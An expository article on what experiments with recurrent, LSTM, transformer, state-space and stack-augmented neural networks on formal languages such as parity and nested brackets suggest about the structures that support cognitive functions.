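# What neural networks and nested patterns show about which structures support which cognitive functions

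## Networks, nested patterns and what it means for a structure to support a function

An artificial neural network is a computer model, originally inspired by neurobiology, made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Engineers use these networks to recognize images and generate text. Cognitive scientists also use them in experiments. They build or train networks that differ in one structural feature, such as a loop in the wiring or an added memory, give them all the same task and see which succeed. The results bear on the older question of which abilities depend on which kinds of organization in the brain.

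Researchers in this area often test networks on nested patterns. A pattern is nested when one unit sits inside another of the same kind, as in "the cat that the dog chased meowed", where a clause about the dog interrupts the clause about the cat. A listener has to remember the cat until its verb arrives. Linguists and computer scientists began working out in the 1950s what kind of memory such patterns require, so an experimenter knows in advance what a network would need to succeed.

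"Structure" here means how a system is organized, as distinct from what it can do. For nervous systems, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) describe it in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* as the basic operations, representations and memory available, and the routes information takes from the senses to action. This description is coarse. A nematode worm's brain contains some feedback connections, but information in it runs mostly one way, from sensing to movement. In a fruit fly's brain, information circles through loops that connect the major systems. Barron and colleagues therefore class only the fly's brain, of the two, as recurrent.

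### The basic kinds of network

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one output. A weight is the strength of one connection and can be positive or negative. Training sets the weights. The network produces an answer, a program measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and changes that weight slightly to reduce it. The cycle then repeats with another example, often many thousands of times.

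In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output without looping back. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, explains that such a network can still approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if it has enough units between input and output.

A recurrent network contains at least one loop, so that its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next; the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* makes the loop the defining feature. Such a network typically reads a sequence one item at a time. At step t it combines the new item x(t) with its hidden state h(t−1), the numbers it carries over from the step before, and the result is the new hidden state:

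h(t) = R(x(t), h(t−1))

A recurrent network applies the same function R, with the same weights, at every step, so its input can be of any length. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signals shrink toward zero or grow out of control as they travel back through the steps. Two popular variants, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), ease the problem with gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add. The two differ in their ability to count, as a later part of this section shows, though many people treat them as near-equivalents.

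Researchers at Google proposed the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017. It is entirely feedforward. Instead of a loop, it uses attention, a mechanism by which each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions. As Millière (2025) notes in *Transformers*, this design lets a transformer process many elements in parallel, whereas earlier designs processed them one by one.

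### Recurrence, recursion and hierarchy

These words sound alike or turn up together, and researchers have often run them together.

Recurrence is a loop in a network's wiring. For example, a network that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd needs a loop to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even, which changes at each 1. The task requires this loop even though nothing in the task contains a smaller copy of itself.

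Recursion is a rule that applies to its own output. Martins, Cook and Villringer (2026), in *Recursion beyond language*, give the rule "take the last number and add one", which produces the endless flat list 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hierarchy, meaning parts within parts, can also exist without recursion. One rule that puts a B inside an A and another that puts a C inside a B produce A[B[C]] but nothing deeper, because the depth cannot exceed the number of rules. When recursion and hierarchy are combined, the depth has no limit, as in "committee", "student committee" and "medical student committee", where each phrase sits inside a larger phrase of the same type.

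In *On recursion*, Watumull, Hauser and colleagues (2014) complain that this confusion has led people to misread their well-known hypothesis about what is unique to human language. They had framed it in terms of recursion in the mathematical sense, but say readers have commonly taken it as a claim about the ability to embed one phrase in another. Experimenters can also misinterpret nested figures. Martins and colleagues show that a recursive rule and a rule that merely adds items at a fixed level can produce the same figure, so experimenters cannot tell from the finished pattern which rule produced it.

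### The ladder of formal languages

A formal language is a set of symbol strings defined by exact rules. The strings have no meaning. The Chomsky hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, sorts these languages by the simplest abstract machine that can recognize them, meaning that it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. Every machine in the hierarchy has a controller with a fixed number of internal states, but the memory attached to the controller differs between levels.

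| Pattern | Example strings | Memory beyond the fixed states | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab repeated | ab, abab, ababab | none | finite-state automaton |
| n a's, then n b's | ab, aabb, aaabbb | one counter | counter machine |
| matched brackets of two kinds |[], [()] | a stack | pushdown automaton |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | abc, aabbcc | a tape as long as the input (or two counters) | linear bounded automaton |

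At the very top stands the Turing machine, whose tape is unlimited and which can compute anything computable.

Some English phrases follow the pattern in the table's top row. *One model for the learning of language* (2022) gives the example "two boats, three accordions, and six babies", where a noun follows each number word. A machine that handles this pattern only needs to track which kind of word comes next.

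No machine with a fixed number of states can check, for every n, that n a's are followed by n b's. Suppose a machine has 100 states and is given strings of 1 to 101 a's. There are more strings than states, so two of them, say those with 17 and 60 a's, must leave the machine in the same state, and it will treat them alike from then on. If it accepts 17 a's followed by 17 b's, it also wrongly accepts 60 a's followed by 17 b's. Adding states lets the machine handle longer strings, but it still fails eventually. A machine with a counter can do the task by adding one for each a, subtracting one for each b, and accepting if the count ends at zero.

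Counters also fail when the items to be matched come in different kinds. In the string ([)], the round brackets balance and so do the square ones, so a separate counter for each kind would accept the string even though the brackets cross. Rejecting such strings takes a stack, a memory that returns the last item stored first, so that the most recently opened bracket has to close first. Nested clauses pose the same problem when each verb has to agree with its own noun.

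A machine with one stack cannot recognize strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, because matching the b's to the a's empties the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the c's. Chomsky's hierarchy therefore places this pattern a level higher, with machines that can read and rewrite anywhere on a tape. But two counters are also enough. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out that counter machines that take one step per input symbol do not fit neatly into the hierarchy, since they recognize this higher-level pattern but fail on palindromes, which a stack can handle. Neural networks do not match the hierarchy's levels either. Transformers fail or struggle on certain finite-state languages but do very well on counting tasks at higher levels, according to the review *Fast weight programming and linear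 transformers* (2025).

According to Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, many papers have concluded too much from a person, an animal or a network mastering n a's followed by n b's. One can solve the task by counting the a's and b's and comparing the totals, by pairing each b with the most recent unpaired a, or by pairing the first a with the first b, the second with the second and so on. Success therefore shows that the system has some memory beyond a fixed set of states, but not what kind of memory it has or whether it uses recursion.

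Even that conclusion depends on the tests. The proofs all assume that strings have no maximum length, but a finite-state machine can handle any finite set of strings by listing them. If an experimenter presents only strings with n equal to 2 or 3, two stored templates are enough. Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious case of this problem in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*. Their strings were all 12 letters long. On the patterns that in theory need a stack, a network that saw 7 letters at a time could do well by checking whether the first and last letters of each window made a legal pair, which works only because the length never varies.

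The ladder is useful even for finite systems such as brains, as a guide to which patterns take few resources to process and which take many. Fitch and Friederici support this with an argument from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. In an ordinary English sentence, 15 words can stand between a noun and its verb. A finite-state model that tracks word-to-word probabilities across such a gap needs, even on generous assumptions, about 4 to the power 15 parameters, more than a billion, and a child would have to learn them all. A stack of limited depth handles the long gap easily and, like people, fails after a few levels of nesting.

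### Four claims behind "structure S supports function F"

Papers that compare networks tend to conclude that some structure "supports", "enables" or "is needed for" some ability. At least four different claims hide behind these phrases:

- Expressivity: some network with S, given the right weights, does F.
- Learnability: training finds such weights.
- Generalization: the solution that training finds also works beyond the training cases, for instance on longer or more deeply nested strings.
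- Necessity: no network without S does F within stated limits of size, time and numerical precision.

*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) addresses only whether suitable weights exist and leaves open whether training could find them. Voudouris and colleagues instead emphasize what networks can learn in finite time.

The a's-and-b's language shows how different the claims can be. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand with a memory of three numbers. One goes up by one at each a and down by one at each b; the other two stay at one and help produce the output. The network made no errors for any n from 1 to 1,500, and one can show that it is correct for every n. The architecture is therefore expressive enough for this language.

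Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of exactly the same size in the usual way, trying 3,360 combinations of settings. The longest training string had 21 a's. The best network was right up to n = 72, more than three times that length, but at 73 it began to accept strings that were one b short. Weiss and colleagues had seen much the same in a larger LSTM, which was trained up to n = 100 and worked until 256. They traced the drift in its count to gates that never fully open or close, so that the counter might rise by 0.99 and fall by only 0.98. "Failure" is a slightly harsh word for networks that learned the right method but applied it imprecisely, though they do fail to generalize as claimed.

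The evidence points firmly to the training, rather than the architecture, as the problem. Standard training rewards a close fit to the examples, sometimes with a penalty for large weights. Lan and colleagues found that with such penalties, networks worse than the hand-built one got better scores. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started training at a perfect solution. The weights moved away from it, and performance on the test strings got worse.

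Both teams favor an alternative called minimum description length, which scores a network by the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. A perfect counter also does well under this score. For brackets of a single kind, Abudy and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that could change both weights and wiring. The error on test strings ended 0.1% above the theoretical minimum with the new score, compared with 7.5% to 15.1% above it with the standard penalties or none. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already used the score to find small networks for several counting languages and proved them correct for inputs of any length. However, backpropagation cannot optimize this score, so the searches are slow.

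Even many failed training runs therefore do not show that a task requires a structure the network lacks. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, with sequences of up to 40 symbols in training and up to 500 in testing. At reversing a string, the best simple recurrent network got 62% of the symbols right, where guessing gets 50%, and the best network with an added stack got all of them right. This result does not show that the task needs a stack because, as Delétang and colleagues note, the simple network might solve it with weights that their training method did not find.

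Showing that a structure is necessary for a function requires a proof, and one can be built from the GRU's update rule, which confines every number in the hidden state to the range from −1 to 1. At finite precision, that range contains only so many distinct values, so the network has a fixed number of possible states. The argument about 17 and 60 a's therefore applies in full, and no choice of weights lets a GRU match a's with b's at every length. The LSTM doesn't have this limit because its update rule doesn't cap the number in its memory cell.

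What a network can compute depends on the limits set on its precision, computing time and size. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines, and that with infinite precision and some further idealizations they are at least as powerful as a machine with a stack. A well-known older result shows that recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines, but it relies on infinite precision and unlimited computing time. The construction stores a whole stack in the digits of one number, and Weiss and colleagues calculated that an ordinary 32-bit number runs out of room after about 15 items. Size matters too, because a large enough feedforward network can approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs. Nobody can therefore prove that such a task requires loops without first limiting the number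 of units or layers.

We could conclude that brains must share a network's structure only if that structure were necessary for the function. Expressivity, learnability and generalization all concern whether a structure is sufficient, and other structures may be sufficient too. If an LSTM learns to match a's with b's, a crow that does the same may be using a counter, a stack, a set of stored templates or something nobody has thought of. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, recurrent networks demonstrate what loops may be able to learn, but a large gap remains because researchers still have to establish whether anything similar happens in a brain.

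A necessity proof closes part of that gap if the brain falls within the limits the proof assumes and performs the function the proof covers. For the a's and b's, that function is matching at any length, not just up to four or five. The proof then establishes that the brain needs a memory that can keep growing, but not how that memory is wired. A counter, a stack and a tape all meet the requirement.

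## Recurrence: carrying a state from one moment to the next

A recurrent network's only record of the past is its state s, which it updates at each step from the old state and the latest input x: s_t = f(s_(t−1), x_t). The state must hold everything the network will need later, which can be far less than the full history. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the example of a game in which one player guesses a number between 1 and 100. A player who has heard that the number is above 50 should not guess 25, but can forget the earlier questions and answers as long as they remember the range of numbers still possible.

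### Parity, a task that needs one bit

Parity is the odd-or-even task from the previous section. Let the state be 0 while the number of 1s is even and 1 while it is odd. It starts at 0, flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. For the string 1011 this gives:

| Symbol read | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 1, and the string does contain an odd number of 1s. One bit would also be enough for a string of a million symbols. If two strings have the same parity so far, adding the same symbols to both will leave their parities equal, so nothing else about the past matters.

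A network could instead count the 1s and check at the end whether the total is odd. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) explain why this is a worse solution in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. After t symbols the count can take up to log2(t+1) bits, so it eventually outgrows any fixed precision. Another part of the network also has to learn to tell odd totals from even ones, which is hard because the answer changes each time the total rises by one.

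Two simple units can do the flipping. Both receive the sum of the old parity and the new symbol, which is 0, 1 or 2. The first unit switches on if the sum is at least 1, and the second switches on only if it is 2. The new parity is the first unit's output minus the second's.

### Unrolling the loop

A recurrent network of n units running for T time steps can be redrawn as a feedforward network with T copies of those units, one for each step. Wherever the original has a connection from unit A to unit B, the feedforward network has a connection with the same weight from A in each copy to B in the next copy. The first copy receives the first input, the second copy receives the second input, and so on.

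The unrolled network has no loops, because every connection runs forward to a later copy. It computes the same thing as the recurrent network. If one copy has the same activity as the recurrent network at that step, the next copy receives the same numbers through the same weights, so it matches at the next step too. A feedforward network of about T times n units can therefore compute in one pass what an n-unit recurrent network computes in T steps. For strings of 100 symbols, the two-unit parity network unrolls into 100 layers of two units each.

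Recurrence, then, is never strictly required for inputs of bounded length, and parity needs a loop only if the strings can be of any length. Mozer and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can compute parity without imitating the loop step by step. Its first layer computes the parity of neighboring pairs, its second combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Strings of 100 symbols then take seven layers instead of 100, although the number of units stays at about 200.

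The loop saves hardware. Two units handle strings of any length, whereas the feedforward versions need about two units per symbol, and one built for 100 symbols has no input for a 101st. Converted to feedforward form, a brain circuit of 1,000 neurons that runs for 100 steps would have 100,000 neurons, with the same connection strengths repeated 100 times. This saving is a good reason to expect loops in brains, but it does not prove that any particular ability depends on them.

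Because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, learning how to treat a 1 in third position also teaches it how to treat a 1 in every other position. A feedforward network whose weights can differ from layer to layer may have to learn each position separately.

### Learning what to carry

In 1990 Jeffrey Elman introduced what psychologists still call the simple recurrent network. At each step, the network copies the activity of its hidden units into a set of "context" units, which feed into the hidden units at the next step along with the new input. Elman trained these networks to predict the next item in a sequence, using the item that actually came next as the correct answer. After "boy chased by dogs", for example, such a network can learn to expect "runs" rather than "run", even though the plural "dogs" is closer to the verb.

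Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland applied the design to finite-state grammars in 1989, before Elman's article was published. A finite-state grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter. Following arrows from the start to an exit and writing down their letters produces a legal string. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trained network's hidden activity came to represent the points in the diagram. The network received only letters, so training, which took 60,000 strings, had produced a state that recorded each string's current position in the grammar.

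Longer gaps are harder to learn across. To find out how an early input affected a late error, backpropagation has to send the error signal back through every copy of the unrolled network in between, and each copy multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, and training hardly changes the weights that should have stored the early input. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and the weights jump wildly. Researchers in the 1990s studied this with the "latch" problem, in which a network has to hold on to one bit from the start of a sequence across a long gap. The solution is simple and suitable weights exist, but they are hard to find by training.

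The LSTM deals with this problem by giving each unit a memory cell that changes mainly by addition:

new cell = (keep gate × old cell) + (write gate × new content)

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous output. Along the direct path through the cell, only the keep gate scales the error signal at each step backward. With the gate at 0.999, about 90% of the signal survives 100 steps. The network can also learn when to open and close the gates, so it can store an incoming bit and protect it until it is needed. The GRU does much the same with fewer parts, using a single gate to mix old and new content in shares that add up to one.

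Gates thus mostly help training find a solution. A plain recurrent network already has the capacity for a task like parity, which has a fixed number of states. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), plain recurrent networks trained on strings of 16 symbols were still perfectly accurate at 64 symbols, in all five runs on parity and all five on counting modulo 3. In an exploratory run with only 500 training strings, Alamia and colleagues also found signs that an LSTM, which has gates, would need more data than their plain networks.

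### A comparison with people learning the same grammars

Most earlier models of grammar learning had trained on thousands of strings or more, while a person in a grammar-learning experiment sees a few hundred. Alamia and colleagues chose 500 strings to give people and networks nearly the same amount of practice, then asked whether recurrent or feedforward networks behaved more like the people.

Fifty-six adults each learned one of four grammars. Two were finite-state grammars, called A and B, with strings of up to 12 letters. The other two used strings of 4, 6 or 8 letters, made from five pairs of letters. The second half of each string contained the partners of the letters in the first half. One grammar put the partners in reverse order, so the pairs were nested, while the other kept the original order, so the pairs crossed. Participants saw one string at a time, judged whether it was correct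 and got immediate feedback. They did this 480 times without being told that there were rules.

The networks trained on 500 strings, each seen once. For each grammar, network type and each of four network sizes, the team tried 120 combinations of depth and learning rate, with 20 random starts per combination. They picked the recurrent network and the feedforward network whose final accuracy came closest to the human average, and compared those networks' learning curves with the human ones.

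People learned all four grammars better than chance. On the nested and crossed grammars, the recurrent networks' curves were indistinguishable from the human ones, while the feedforward networks did clearly worse. On grammar A, the recurrent networks differed somewhat from people, but the feedforward networks differed much more. On grammar B, neither type of network differed from people. The team then trained both types on ten finite-state grammars, eight of them new. The recurrent networks outperformed the feedforward ones on all ten, but by less on the more complicated grammars.

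These results favor recurrent networks as models of how people learn from little data, though "closer to human" mostly meant "more accurate" here. The feedforward networks were less accurate than people, so the most accurate of them was automatically the most human-like. They also received the whole string at once, with separate weights for each position, so they had to learn from 500 examples what a recurrent network gets from reusing its weights. The two types also used different training algorithms, so the comparison was not quite even.

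With more data, about 10,000 examples, recurrent networks still led on grammars A and B, at roughly 95% against 85%, but both types of network reached about 75% on the nested and crossed grammars. This suggests that the recurrent networks' earlier advantage on the nested and crossed grammars came more from learning faster than from being able to learn more. The strings had at most eight letters, so the task did not require a loop, let alone a stack.

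Alamia and colleagues varied recurrence, not recursion, and their recurrent networks did well on finite-state grammars that involve no nesting. Yet they conclude that their results point to an essential role for "recursion" in grammar learning. They also suggest that recurrent networks model conscious rule learning and feedforward networks model unconscious learning, partly because participants could answer more questions about grammar A than about grammar B. The idea is interesting, but a contrast between two grammars is weak support for it.

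### Loops that do not track state

The plain networks in these experiments share a practical drawback. A computer has to finish one step before it can start the next, which makes training on long texts slow. Many newer recurrent networks, including the state-space models S4 and Mamba, avoid this with a linear update:

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + B(x_t)

Each step multiplies the old state h by a transition matrix A and adds a term B. A and B may depend on the input, but the step applies no nonlinear function to the state. Two steps in a row are therefore equivalent to a single step of the same form, so a computer can merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A text of 64,000 words takes about 16 rounds.

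This speed can weaken a network's ability to keep track of a changing state, which is the purpose of recurrence. In Mamba, the transition matrix is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. The original design also keeps these multipliers between 0 and 1. Suppose such a network has to track parity while reading a long run of 1s. Parity flips at every step, so the state should flip too. But with a multiplier of 0.5 and 1 added each time, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. Other permitted multipliers make it approach a different value or grow steadily. Eventually the computer, with its limited precision, can no longer distinguish one state from the next, and the output stops changing.

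A multiplier of −1 solves the problem. If the network multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1 whenever it reads a 1, the state goes 1, 0, 1, 0 through a run of 1s. When it reads a 0, it multiplies by 1 and adds nothing, so the state stays the same. Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks need something of this kind. Their condition concerns a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches, shrinks or flips particular directions in the state. At finite precision, a linear recurrent network can compute parity at every length only if some transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

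A different weakness appears when a network has to track permutations. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and the task is to work out where it ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5". A nonlinear recurrent network can store the current arrangement and update it at each swap. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, S4 and Mamba cannot do this for lists of arbitrary length.

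The proof concerns how much of the computation must happen in sequence. The state after many steps depends on the product of all the transition matrices. When these are diagonal, as in Mamba, the product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so its product is a power of that matrix. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute either kind of product for inputs of any length. Composing permutations of five items is conjectured to need more layers as the list gets longer. The same argument limits transformers. It doesn't rule out computing parity, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do, so Mamba's failure at parity must come from its positive multipliers.

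Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each. Order makes no difference in one task, addition modulo 60, but matters in the other two. A single-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. On the order-sensitive tasks, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. This happened even on the easier of the two, which the theorem does not rule out for these models, so part of the difficulty may lie in training.

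### Repairing linear recurrence

A small change fixes the parity failure. Grazzi and colleagues widened the multipliers' range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and trained on strings of up to 40 symbols. On strings of 40 to 256 symbols, Mamba's best score rose from 0 to 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for DeltaNet, a linear network with a richer transition matrix, rose from 0.02 to 1.

Extending the range has a larger effect in DeltaNet, because its matrix can mix the numbers in the state. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, work through the smallest case, where the state holds two numbers, such as (7, 3). With the old range, the matrix can at most shrink the difference between them to zero. This gives (5, 5), and the network can no longer tell which number was which. With the extended range, the matrix can also reverse the difference, which swaps the numbers exactly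 and gives (3, 7).

One DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned to track five items when every instruction was a single swap, but it did not learn the full task, in which one instruction can rearrange all five. Such a rearrangement may take four swaps, and DeltaNet performs at most one per step. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore builds each transition matrix from several such operations, which requires more computation.

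Even with negative multipliers, a diagonal network cannot count modulo 3, because the state has to cycle through three values and flipping its sign gives only two. Rotating the state by a third of a turn would work, and multiplying by a complex number can do that. Designers had dropped complex numbers from this family of models because they did not seem to help with language. *Mamba-3* (2026) brought them back to improve state tracking. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports that, after correcting for guessing, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 95% on counting modulo 3, compared with about 4% and 0% for Mamba-2. With rotations by a fixed angle, the scores were only about 4% and 1%. The angle has to depend on the input, since a 1 should turn the state and a 0 should leave it unchanged.

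Rotations in a plane add up to the same total in any order, so they do not solve the cup game, where order matters. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection to the update, which makes swaps possible, and reports that the modified model tracks permutations of five items better than standard Mamba-3 does.

Even a network with the right matrices may not learn to use them well. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) traces one failure to the added term B. Networks with this term fitted training sequences of 32 steps but collapsed on longer ones. Networks of the same size without it learned the exact rule and stayed correct up to 512 steps, even for permutations of five items. When training started from an exact solution with the added term at zero, the term grew and ruined performance on long sequences. Training also moved the counting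 networks in the previous section away from a perfect solution. Researchers are still working out what makes recurrent networks generalize to longer sequences. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) trains networks on 2 to 10 swaps, with feedback only on the final arrangement, and tests them on up to 80.

Linear updates still have limits after these repairs. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a network reads a list of one-way links between numbered points and must decide whether a path leads from one given point to another. Each point has at most one outgoing link, and the links come in order. A nonlinear network can keep the current point in its state and update it when a link from that point appears. The team proved, again under a complexity conjecture, that no linear network can solve the task for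 lists of every length. In their experiment, all the networks did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the sizes used in training, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect on graphs of up to 300 points.

A network with that extra power takes longer to run. The same team estimates that a linear network needs only slightly more sequential computation than a transformer, while a nonlinear one probably needs 16 to 20 times as much on texts of 64,000 to a million words. This is a problem for engineers with parallel hardware and huge training sets. An animal has less to gain from giving up nonlinear updates, because it receives its experience one moment at a time anyway.

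Uncertainty causes a different problem. If the input does not show which swap took place, a network may have to keep a probability for each of the 120 possible arrangements of five items. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that these probabilities decay and need to be increased when new evidence arrives. Which ones to increase depends on the current state, but the added term in a linear update depends only on the input.

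A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, which limits how much it can remember even when it tracks changes perfectly. Merrill and colleagues tested this in *Olmo Hybrid* with short pieces of computer code. One task required following swaps among five variables. Their linear network was nearly perfect with negative eigenvalues, but without them it scored 22% after 128 updates, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In another task, the network read a list of 0s and 1s and then had to report the one at a given position. Negative eigenvalues made little difference here. The network got 83% right with 64 items and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. A hybrid that also had attention layers, and so could look back at the list itself, made no errors.

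## Counters and stacks: the memory that nesting needs

A network with a fixed number of states can track parity on strings of any length. Nested brackets are harder because every opening bracket adds something to remember until its partner arrives. If there is only one kind of bracket, a counter is enough, as with the a's and b's. The machine must also reject any string that takes the count below zero. On "(())" the count runs 1, 2, 1, 0. On "())" it runs 1, 0, −1, so the machine rejects the string at the third bracket.

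Two kinds of brackets call for a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top (a "push"), and each closing bracket removes the top item (a "pop") if the two match. For ([]) this gives:

| Symbol read | (start) | ( | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards, top item last | empty | ( | ( [ | ( | empty |

With ([)] the first two steps are the same. The third symbol is a round closing bracket, but the top item is square, so the machine rejects the string. Two counters, one for each kind of bracket, miss the error:

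| String | Round counter | Square counter |
|---|---|---|
| ([]) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| ([)] | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

In both strings, neither counter goes below zero and both end there.

A controller that remembered the last few brackets would catch this string, but it would fail on deeper ones. Suppose a machine has 100 states and two counters, and has just read 20 opening brackets. These could have come in 2^20 orders, about a million, and each order requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Each counter can hold any value from −20 to 20, so the machine has at most 100 × 41 × 41 = 168,100 configurations. At least two orders must therefore leave it in the same configuration, and it will accept the same closing brackets after either one. Adding states or counters only moves the failure to a greater depth, because the number of orders doubles with every bracket and the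 number of configurations grows much more slowly.

This argument assumes that the machine takes one step per symbol. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved that two counters can do anything a Turing machine can if they are given unlimited extra steps. This is possible because a large enough number can encode the contents of a whole stack.

### How an LSTM counts

Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM's memory cell turns into a counter when its keep and write gates are fully open or fully closed:

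| Operation | Keep gate | Write gate | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leave unchanged | 1 | 0 | anything |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 0 | anything |

Training can reach these settings fairly easily, since large weights hold a gate at its limit. A GRU has no equivalent settings, since its single gate cannot keep all of the old value and also add to it.

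The difference appears in trained networks. A GRU trained on n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100, began to accept strings with one b too many once n passed 38, well inside its training range. An LSTM trained on n a's, n b's and n c's, with n up to 50, stayed correct until n = 100, and two of its ten memory cells visibly acted as counters. On random test strings, many of them near misses, the LSTMs scored 100% on the first language and 98.6% on the second, while the GRUs scored about 87% on both.

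A plain recurrent network can also count if its units have no upper limit on their activity. It uses one unit to add up the increases and another to add up the decreases, then checks whether the two totals are equal. Such networks are hard to train because their error signals tend to explode.

Counting is also roughly the limit of what an LSTM can do. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) reports a proof that an LSTM with saturated gates recognizes only languages that some counter machine can recognize. By the argument above, such an LSTM cannot match two kinds of brackets at every depth. Trained networks sometimes learn solutions that depend on intermediate gate values, but according to the survey, these solutions failed when researchers added a little noise during training.

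### A stack that a network can learn to operate

One remedy is to attach a stack to the network and train the network to push and pop at the right times. Researchers were already trying this in the early 1990s. Backpropagation needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the result, but an ordinary stack either pushes or pops, with nothing in between, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect.

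Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, solved this by blending the actions. At each step the network computes a probability for each action, and the stack takes a weighted mixture of the outcomes:

new top = P(push) × new value + P(pop) × item below the top + P(leave) × old top

Suppose the stack has 0.8 on top and 0.3 below, and the new value is 1. If the network pushes with probability 0.9 and pops with probability 0.1, the new top is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The same weighting updates the deeper items. A small change in the push probability makes a small change in the top, so backpropagation can compute whether pushing more would have reduced the error. During training the probabilities move close to 0 or 1, and the stack behaves almost like an ordinary one.

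Joulin and Mikolov removed the network's ordinary loop for these tests, so that only the stacks could carry information forward. They trained on patterns with n below 20 and tested with n up to 60. A network with two stacks solved the pattern of n a's followed by twice as many b's. The first stack grew with each a and shrank with each b, so it was empty after n b's. The network had stored a marker on the second stack at the start of the b's. Once the first stack was empty, the second began to shrink, and it uncovered the marker after n more b's.

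The blending causes errors on long sequences because small imprecisions build up. On strings of n a's, m b's and n + m c's, the stack network handled only 43% of the tested lengths. Rounding its actions to a full push or pop at test time raised this to 100%. However, an LSTM also handled every length of this pattern, which only requires counting. Stacks had a clearer advantage when the task was to repeat a sequence of symbols in reverse. Unlike plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, networks with stacks generalized to longer sequences.

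### The 2022 experiment and a later check

Delétang and colleagues tested this idea across the whole Chomsky hierarchy, using 20,910 models and 15 tasks. In each task, a network read a string and had to produce another, such as the same string reversed. The test strings were much longer than the training strings. The score was the share of output symbols the network got right, and at least 90% counted as success. For each architecture, they reported the best result over ten random starts and various settings, because they wanted to know whether it could learn the task at all.

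Besides LSTMs and transformers, they compared a plain recurrent network with the same kind of network plus a stack or a tape. The tape was a row of memory slots with a reading head that could move in either direction. The table gives the number of tasks each architecture solved:

| Level of task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state (4 tasks) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
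| Needs a stack (4 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs more than one stack (7 tasks) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The stack made a large difference on tasks that need one. On arithmetic with nested brackets, for example, it raised the score from 41% to 96%. But it did not help with repeating a string in its original order, where the first symbol stored has to come out first. The network with a stack scored 53%, near the 50% expected from guessing, while the one with a tape scored 100%. The exception in the bottom row is sorting a list of numbers drawn from a small set. LSTMs and transformers solved this task, which only requires counting how often each number occurred.

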